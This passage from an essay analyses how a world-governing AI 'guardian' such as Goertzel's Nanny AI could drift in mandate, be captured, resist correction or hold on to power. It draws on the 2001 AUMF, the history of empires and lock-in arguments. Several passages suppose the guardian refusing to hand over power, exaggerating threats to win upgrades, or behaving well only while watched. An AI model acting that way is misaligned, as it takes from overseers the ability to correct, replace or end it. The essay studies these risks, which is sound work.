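This result came from a series of extensions. Each new target resembled an earlier one closely enough for government lawyers to defend the extension. Reversing an extension was much harder, because Congress would have needed a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, the debate over the law's future became entangled with the question of how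 to fight Islamic State. In December 2025, more than 22 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell, Congress repealed the separate 1991 and 2002 authorisations for wars against Iraq, but the 2001 law remains in force.

Defenders of the wider reading can fairly say that the threat changed too, since armed groups split, merge and rename themselves. Congress also kept funding the operations and endorsed the phrase "associated forces" in a 2011 law on detention. The drift was therefore partly a result of legislators finding it easier to tolerate than to vote on. Governments may also tolerate drift in a guardian that seems to be keeping them safe.

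### From superintelligence to speech

A guardian's mandate could widen even more easily, because each step would have a good technical reason. To prevent superintelligence, the guardian has to control chips, and as training becomes cheaper it has to restrict research too. Researchers can pass on new methods in papers, lectures and private messages, so it then has to restrict speech. MIRI's draft treaty already covers chips, research and teaching, but states would accept these powers openly when they signed. A guardian with a mandate to prevent superintelligence would drift if it acquired the same powers through its own interpretations of that mandate.

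Goertzel's goals are open to such interpretations. His Nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. Encryption would threaten its surveillance, and a social network might help its opponents organise. The Nanny's inhibition against acts that a large majority would oppose may not prevent its mandate from expanding. Suppose the Nanny extends its mandate in four steps, and a different quarter of the population opposes each one. Every step has 75 percent support, so the inhibition never applies, yet nobody supports the whole resulting mandate.

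An expiry date would limit this drift only if someone other than the guardian or its holder decided whether to renew the mandate. President Bush declared a national emergency the day Congress passed the 2001 law. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed it every September for more than two decades.

Publishing every new interpretation of the guardian's mandate would also help limit drift. Outsiders can trace how the scope of the 2001 law has grown partly because presidents report some of its uses to Congress. *Presidential References to the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Weed 2018) compiles the public record. A guardian would have reason to keep some interpretations secret so that challengers could not plan around them, but it could at least disclose these to a court or assembly with the power to reject them.

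### Correction opens the door to capture

If drift is likely, people will want a way to correct the guardian's goals. But anyone who can change those goals for good reasons can also change them for bad ones, and so capture the guardian. Removing that ability would leave nobody able to repair the guardian if its goals drifted.

Critics put both sides of this dilemma to Goertzel. One suggested that the developers would secretly include an override that made the Nanny obey only them. Goertzel answered that this would be dangerous for the developers, because anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. He also thought a secret override would be less likely if the project were open, international and democratic. He answered only "Oops" to another critic, who asked what would happen if someone discovered a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late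 to undo the mistake.

He does offer a limited form of control, since the Nanny would be open to suggestions that it was misreading its goals. This would work for honest misunderstandings. However, the Nanny would judge the suggestions, and he admits that it might also misread the goal of being open to them. It might also be too easy to persuade, in which case a group could change how it interpreted its goals and would have little need for an override.

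The more likely the guardian is to be faulty, the more valuable it is for people to be able to correct it. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of a serious fault in its goals, and people with the power to correct it would fix four-fifths of such faults. That power would remove 24 percentage points of risk. If a captured guardian is as bad as a faulty one, the power is worth having unless it raises the risk of capture by more than 24 points. If the chance of a fault were only 5 percent, the power would remove just 4 points. Researchers cannot yet reliably verify what goals a model is pursuing, so the higher figure seems a safer assumption for any guardian built soon, which favours keeping it correctable. But the chance that someone misuses the power to correct it accumulates over the years.

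### Slow amendment and other ways out

The most obvious compromise is to allow changes only slowly and with broad consent, as many constitutions do. Amending the American constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and it has happened only 27 times. If changing a guardian required the consent of three-quarters of the United Nations' 193 members, anyone trying to capture the guardian would have to win over or coerce 145 of them, in public and over a long period. This would be good protection as long as the guardian could not coerce them itself.

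The same rule would make urgent repairs very hard. Any 49 members could block an amendment, and the 49 smallest together have less than 1 percent of the world's people. A hostile state could buy enough of their votes to keep a fault in place. Counting population as well as states would make blocking harder, but it would give the largest countries more power.

A slow amendment process might also fail to keep up with events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse. If a century of progress took five years, a two-year amendment process would span forty years' worth of progress at the old pace. A successful guardian would prevent much of this acceleration by holding back the AI that would cause it. The problem is worst for a guardian that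 permits rapid progress in other fields, or that has begun to lose control.

Making it easier to suspend the guardian's powers than to add to them would ease the conflict. A minority of members might be able to suspend a power, while adding one would take a large majority and a long delay. A small group that captured the suspension procedure could stop the guardian from acting but could not turn it against anyone. These rules would work well against a widening mandate, but a state could suspend enforcement just before finishing a forbidden training run. Suspension could therefore apply only to the use of force and leave monitoring in place, though monitoring alone would not stop the run.

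Another option is to let officials restore an earlier version of the guardian that many parties have examined, but not install a new one. They could then undo changes from retraining, and anyone who seized control could not write new goals. But they could not fix a fault present from the beginning, and an old version might fail to recognise newer kinds of AI project.

Goertzel says that people should get a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power. A trial would reveal obvious faults while they were still easy to correct. But a model that seeks reward behaves well during a trial for the same reason that it behaves well in training, so good behaviour is limited evidence of what it would do once nobody could remove it. Builders who fixed the guardian's goals after a successful trial would give up the ability to correct it when they knew least about how it behaved with full power.

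None of these arrangements fully avoids the dilemma. A guardian that is easy to suspend, can be restored to earlier versions and can be amended only slowly would probably pose less risk than one that is permanently locked or under an ordinary chain of command. People outside the guardian would still need the power to make it obey their decision.

### Pressure to upgrade

A guardian's operators might want to leave a well-tested system alone, but hidden rivals could force them to change it. Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees, a comparison that holds only while the Nanny remains far more capable than those it supervises.

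Suppose a hidden project starts with a thousandth of the effective computing power of a guardian that never improves. If better methods triple the project's effective power each year, it catches up in a little over six years. If the guardian slows research to a tenth of its former pace, the project needs about 63 years, which is still much less than the Nanny's 200-year term. In the slow case, the guardian could stay ahead by improving about 12 percent a year. In the fast case, it would have to triple its effective power every year, but its inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence is meant to prevent that.

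Each upgrade is another chance for the guardian's goals to change. Suppose auditors approve a new version if it decides at most 1 percent of test cases differently from the previous one. After 50 upgrades, the guardian could decide up to half of the cases differently from the original, even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this, but some differences would be improvements, and auditors would have to work out which ones. They would also be judging a system more capable than any they had examined, perhaps with help from the version it would replace.

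The best evidence that an upgrade is urgent would come from the guardian, since nobody else would know as much about hidden projects. A guardian or holder that wanted more power could exaggerate the threat. The people approving upgrades would need their own sources of intelligence, and could require the old and new versions to agree before either did anything irreversible. Requiring agreement would slow the guardian's response to a real rival. Goertzel's reply to Omohundro also assumes that the Nanny has no competitor of similar strength, so it would not apply if a rival came close.

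## How a guardian's rule could decline or be ended

Hegemons have usually lost their position gradually and unwillingly, but some designs for a guardian include an end date. A guardian that stayed ahead of its rivals and avoided capture might still decline for the same reasons as hegemons, or refuse to give up power on the planned date.

### Why hegemons decline

Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state extends its control until further expansion costs more than it brings in. Keeping its position then becomes more and more expensive, because rivals arm themselves and allies let it pay for their defence. The state's own people grow used to prosperity and want more private consumption and public services, which leaves less to invest. Other states also adopt its methods of production and warfare without having paid to develop them.

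A hegemon can get into trouble if the cost of keeping order grows even slightly faster than its income. Suppose it spends 5 percent of its income on keeping order. If its income grows 2 percent a year and the cost grows 4 percent, keeping order will take 13 percent of its income after fifty years and 35 percent after a century.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy used the term "imperial overstretch" for a similar problem, in which a great power's commitments abroad outgrow the economy that has to support them. Habsburg Spain fought on so many fronts that it repeatedly defaulted on its debts despite its American silver. Kennedy warned that the United States risked overstretch too, but it was the Soviet Union that collapsed, in 1991, and the American economy boomed in the 1990s. His history is good evidence that military power needs an economic base,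 but it is a poor guide to when a power will decline.

### How long empires have lasted

Too few hegemons have existed to measure how long hegemony lasts, but historians have dated many empires. In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, as we would expect if an empire has the same chance of ending each year, however old it is.

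Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern among 168 empires from the last five thousand years, which lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. If the chance of surviving t years is e^(−t/298), about half of empires should reach 200 years and 3.5 percent should reach a thousand. Five of the 168, or 3 percent, lasted more than a thousand years.

These figures depend on what counts as one empire. In the data, the Roman Empire is one long-lived empire, but each Chinese dynasty is counted separately. Ciliberti found no statistically significant departure from an exponential curve, but he notes that this doesn't prove the curve is right. His test was also lenient, because he had fitted the curve's average to the same data. And each empire's risk of falling could rise with age even if the risk across all empires looks constant, because fragile empires fall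 early and the older group contains more of the sturdy ones.

Another study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), did find that states age. The risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The paper suggests environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible causes. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* puts the sample at 324 states. It quotes the archaeologist Tim Kohler as saying that outside shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Ciliberti gives more weight to rare outside events such as invasions. In his data, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew, stayed near their largest size and then ended suddenly, so size was often a poor warning of collapse.

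None of these empires ruled the world, so all of them had neighbours who could invade, take in refugees or offer a different example. Their lifespans are a reasonable starting point for estimating how long a guardian would last if it still had strong rivals, but they are much less useful if it had none.

### Kant and Wendt on world empires

Immanuel Kant, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), preferred separate states, even with the risk of war, to one "universal monarchy". He thought laws lose force as the territory under them grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, which "falls into anarchy after stifling the seeds of the good". In his view, a better peace comes from independent states that compete and keep each other in balance.

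In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt thinks modern technology makes it possible to enforce political authority worldwide, but he expects a world empire to fail because people want recognition, meaning that others accept them as equals with rights. If one state conquered all the others and denied them recognition, they would eventually try to break away, and suppressing them would be expensive. Following the philosopher Hegel, Wendt adds that a master gains little from the respect of slaves he does not respect. If the conqueror instead recognised its subjects as full equals, its empire would become a stable world state.

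Wendt concedes that unequal orders have survived for long periods, because people often value their lives above recognition, some come to believe they deserve no better, and those who want to rebel struggle to act together. He still predicts that a world empire will end, but his argument is little help in predicting when.

### Would the same causes weaken a guardian?

Rising enforcement costs could weaken almost any guardian. As training becomes cheaper, the guardian has more sites to watch. If it holds back AI in general, the economy that funds enforcement also grows more slowly. But AI might also make surveillance cheaper every year. Enforcement takes a rising share of income only if its cost grows faster than the economy, and nobody knows whether it would.

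A guardian exists to prevent the spread of technology, which hegemons have tried to do before. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America without revealing his trade and soon rebuilt the machines there with the help of local craftsmen. A guardian could watch people far more closely than British port officials did, but a model is much easier to smuggle than a spinning machine.

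Growing consumption would weaken a guardian only if it had to satisfy people. A state that controlled a guardian would have voters, and a monopoly on advanced AI might make them rich and unwilling to pay for policing. A gatekeeper that no one controlled would have no voters. Goertzel's Nanny falls between these cases, because its duty to end disease and scarcity would compete with enforcement for resources.

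Overstretch would be harder for a guardian to correct than for an ordinary great power. Before 1914, Britain allied with Japan and accepted American dominance in the Caribbean to concentrate its fleet against Germany. A guardian could not leave a region to another power in this way, because someone there could then build a rival AI.

Kant's point about distance seems weaker for AI, because a guardian's copies could apply the same rule everywhere without waiting for orders from a distant capital. But a despotism can stifle good ideas even without that distance, and a guardian that suppressed AI research might also suppress work that would have made the guardian safer or unnecessary.

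Wendt's argument depends on whether the guardian has a human holder. A machine that does not want respect would not mind that its subjects' respect was worthless, and with enough robots it could suppress them easily. Their resentment would remain, though it might never lead to a successful revolt. A human holder has more reason to treat other people as equals. Other countries would at least be equal under the law if the holder's own companies had to obey the ban, but exempting those companies would show everyone else that they were not equals.

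### The case for near-permanence

Some writers, including Bostrom, think a singleton might never decline. Hoffman goes further in *Paths to singleton*, treating singletons as always stable because they would have the motive and the ability to suppress rivals. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. It also considers only rivals, not rising costs, faults in the system or conflict inside it.

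The economist Bryan Caplan has a better argument, based on how totalitarian regimes ended. In an extract from his book chapter on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main ones were short-lived. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years before military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan asks whether these short lives were inevitable or lucky for the rest of the world.

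Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession. The regime lasts if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. But while freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind. Those leaders then see that people live better elsewhere and may stop believing in the system. For Caplan, the two great dangers are therefore a world government, which would have no freer countries to compete with, and technology that might solve the problem of succession. A guardian could bring both, because it would face no outside competitor and would not grow old.

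In the chapter, which he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 percent. He calls this guesswork, but it implies that such a government would be unusually durable. Even if one were certain to arise, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 5 percent, compared with the 3 percent of Ciliberti's empires that lasted that long. If the chance of one arising were only a quarter, its chance of lasting would be 20 percent. Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for world government. This warning is most persuasive to readers who share his view that most feared catastrophes, including AI, are unlikely.

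Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most technical argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Riedel, as *What is lock-in* explains, considers values locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. The three authors argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue it for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that this is likely to happen. Their argument has roughly four steps:

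1. Builders specify the values in detail, perhaps by storing digital copies of human minds that later systems can consult.
2. They train AI systems that reliably pursue those values, which requires them to have solved alignment.
3. They keep many copies of the values and the systems in different places, compare them regularly and restore any that have changed.
4. They give these systems enough power to defeat any rival and survive any natural disaster.

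Step 3 relies on error correction, which already protects ordinary digital data. If each copy of the values has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in any year, a single copy would probably not survive a thousand years. If there are five independent copies and the majority restores any that differ, the values are lost only if at least three fail in the same year. The chance of this is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in a hundred million a year. Over a million years, the chance of losing the values is about 1 percent.

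### What could still end it

That result assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of a fault that corrupts all five copies at once, perhaps from a design error they share, the chance of losing the values within a million years rises to about 63 percent. Using different designs would reduce the risk of shared faults but make the copies more likely to disagree.

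Error correction also preserves a goal's wording better than its meaning. Suppose a guardian must prevent a second superintelligence, and people later learn to run copies of human minds on computers at a thousand times normal speed. The guardian's builders may never have decided whether a group of such minds counts as a superintelligence. Finnveden and his co-authors would let the guardian consult stored digital copies of human minds on such questions. But nobody can yet make a working copy, and the stored minds might disagree or badly misjudge a world they had never seen.

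Internal conflict could end a guardian's rule too. Copies of the guardian in different places would receive different evidence and might reach different conclusions about what the rules require. If each side classified the other as corrupted, restoring the majority's version might mean fighting the minority. The people who control a guardian could also quarrel. In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent*, one commenter suggests that a cure for ageing would let a single dictator rule indefinitely. That would remove the problem of succession, but ambitious deputies could no longer wait for him to die and would have more reason to plot against him.

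Supporters of the lock-in argument acknowledge that it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he later called his account of this "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes. *Stable totalitarianism* describes such an outcome as possible but not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and other countries.

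Lasting a million years is also far harder than lasting 200. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, a guardian would need a yearly risk of ending below about 0.7 in a million, roughly one five-thousandth of the average for the empires in Ciliberti's data. To have a 90 percent chance of completing Goertzel's 200-year term, its yearly risk could be as high as 0.05 percent, about a sixth of that average. A guardian could easily last long enough to ruin several generations' lives and still fall far short of true lock-in.

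### Endings planned in advance

A guardian's builders could plan for its rule to end. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* lists three possibilities for how long to hold back the Singularity: until a set time has passed, until set conditions are met, or permanently. Any planned ending needs someone to decide when it is due, a way to hold the guardian to it, and a plan for the projects that the guardian has suppressed.

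| Ending | Who decides that it is due | What could make it binding | Suppressed projects the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's handover | The Nanny | Only the goals its builders gave it | The successor AI decides |
| Fixed expiry date | Nobody, if nobody can move the date | Chips that stop without new keys from outsiders | All can restart at once |
| Renewal vote | The members who vote | Powers that lapse unless enough members renew them | They restart if the vote fails |
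| Transfer to a shared institution | The holder, or a treaty that sets the date | Handing over keys and staff in stages | They stay closed unless the institution changes the rules |

Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to hand control to a better AI within 200 years, but a commenter on his essay objected that this AI would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it would require research and prototypes. The Nanny would also have to judge whether the successor was ready. If no safe successor existed after 200 years, the Nanny could either stay in power past the deadline or give control to a system that might be dangerous. No outsider could enforce the deadline, because the Nanny would have prevented anyone else from becoming strong enough to do so.

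An expiry date can bind a powerful institution if other people control something it needs. The Second Bank of the United States, in effect the country's central bank, received a twenty-year federal charter in 1816. President Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832 and then moved the government's deposits to other banks. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut lending sharply to force the government to back down. This hurt many businesses, but the charter still expired in 1836. The bank had no army and could not keep its federal privileges without Congress. A guardian's builders could create a similar dependence by designing its chips to need new keys from several governments every year, as long as the guardian couldn't make its own chips or take the keys by force.

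An abrupt expiry could be very dangerous even if everyone respected it. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year during a ten-year ban, the same money will buy about 54 times as much computing power when the ban ends. Companies and states would also prepare by hiring researchers and collecting chips, and each would fear that the others had prepared better. The guardian could instead triple its limit on training each year, which would raise it a hundredfold in just over four years. Inspectors could watch for problems at each step, but only if the guardian kept enough power to stop the process.

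Renewal votes would let people respond to new evidence, whereas a fixed end date might fall at a bad time. They would also make a very long term unlikely. If members vote every five years and each vote has a 95 percent chance of renewing the guardian, it has a 13 percent chance of surviving all forty votes over 200 years. Members might vote to end its rule because they had forgotten the danger. That mistake could be hard to reverse, since a restored guardian would first have to close every project started in the meantime. But votes that always renewed the guardian would offer no protection.

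The handover of the Panama Canal is an encouraging example of a planned transfer. In 1977 the United States agreed to give the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. A joint commission ran it in the meantime, with more and more Panamanian staff and, from 1990, a Panamanian administrator. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 but still handed over the canal on time. Keeping it would have angered much of Latin America, and the canal mattered less to the United States than it had before the Second World War. Whoever controlled a guardian would be giving up something far more valuable, and might secretly keep a way to take it back.

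Transferring control of a guardian to a shared institution avoids a sudden rush to build AI, because the ban on rival projects stays in force. But the guardian's rule would continue under the institution, which would still need a way to end it. The transfer would be most believable if it began while other states could still punish the current holder for stopping halfway.

### Would the time be useful?

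A pause reduces the danger only if people use it to learn how to build advanced AI safely. Suppose that building it today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that research during the pause halves this risk every twenty years. Suppose also that the guardian has a constant yearly risk of going permanently wrong, for instance through capture. The table shows the chance that either the guardian goes wrong or the AI built after the pause causes a catastrophe.

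| Length of pause | Guardian's yearly risk is 0.1% | Guardian's yearly risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 20 years | 12% | 19% |
| 50 years | 8% | 25% |
| 200 years | 18% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a longer pause is not always safer. Most of the benefit comes in the first few decades, while the risk from the guardian keeps adding up. A pause of 50 years is much better than 200 with the safer guardian, but even a short pause hardly helps with the riskier one. If safety research made no progress, any pause would increase the total risk.

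Safety research might well make progress under a ban. People could study existing models in detail, work on the mathematics of alignment and build better institutions without hurrying to beat a competitor. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems, which nobody could study without breaking the ban. The guardian could license a few closely watched laboratories to build these systems, which would make those laboratories the most likely source of both a solution and an accident.

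Merely postponing a catastrophe also has value. If everyone would otherwise die next year, a fifty-year delay would give billions of people most of a normal life. This is a strong reason to want a pause if catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain, though a weaker one if people would spend those years under an oppressive guardian.

### When nothing can replace the ruler

The things that ended past regimes also corrected their mistakes. After Mao died in 1976, China's new leaders could see how much richer their neighbours had become. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, shortly before he began opening China's economy. A regime with an undying ruler and no richer neighbours might have kept Mao's policies, and its people might never have learned how much better off they could be.

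A lasting guardian would have no successor to change its policies and no rival to reveal their drawbacks. Its error correction would also preserve its mistakes. If it had wrongly banned a safe line of medical research, the other copies would treat any copy that began to permit the research as corrupted and restore that copy to its earlier state.
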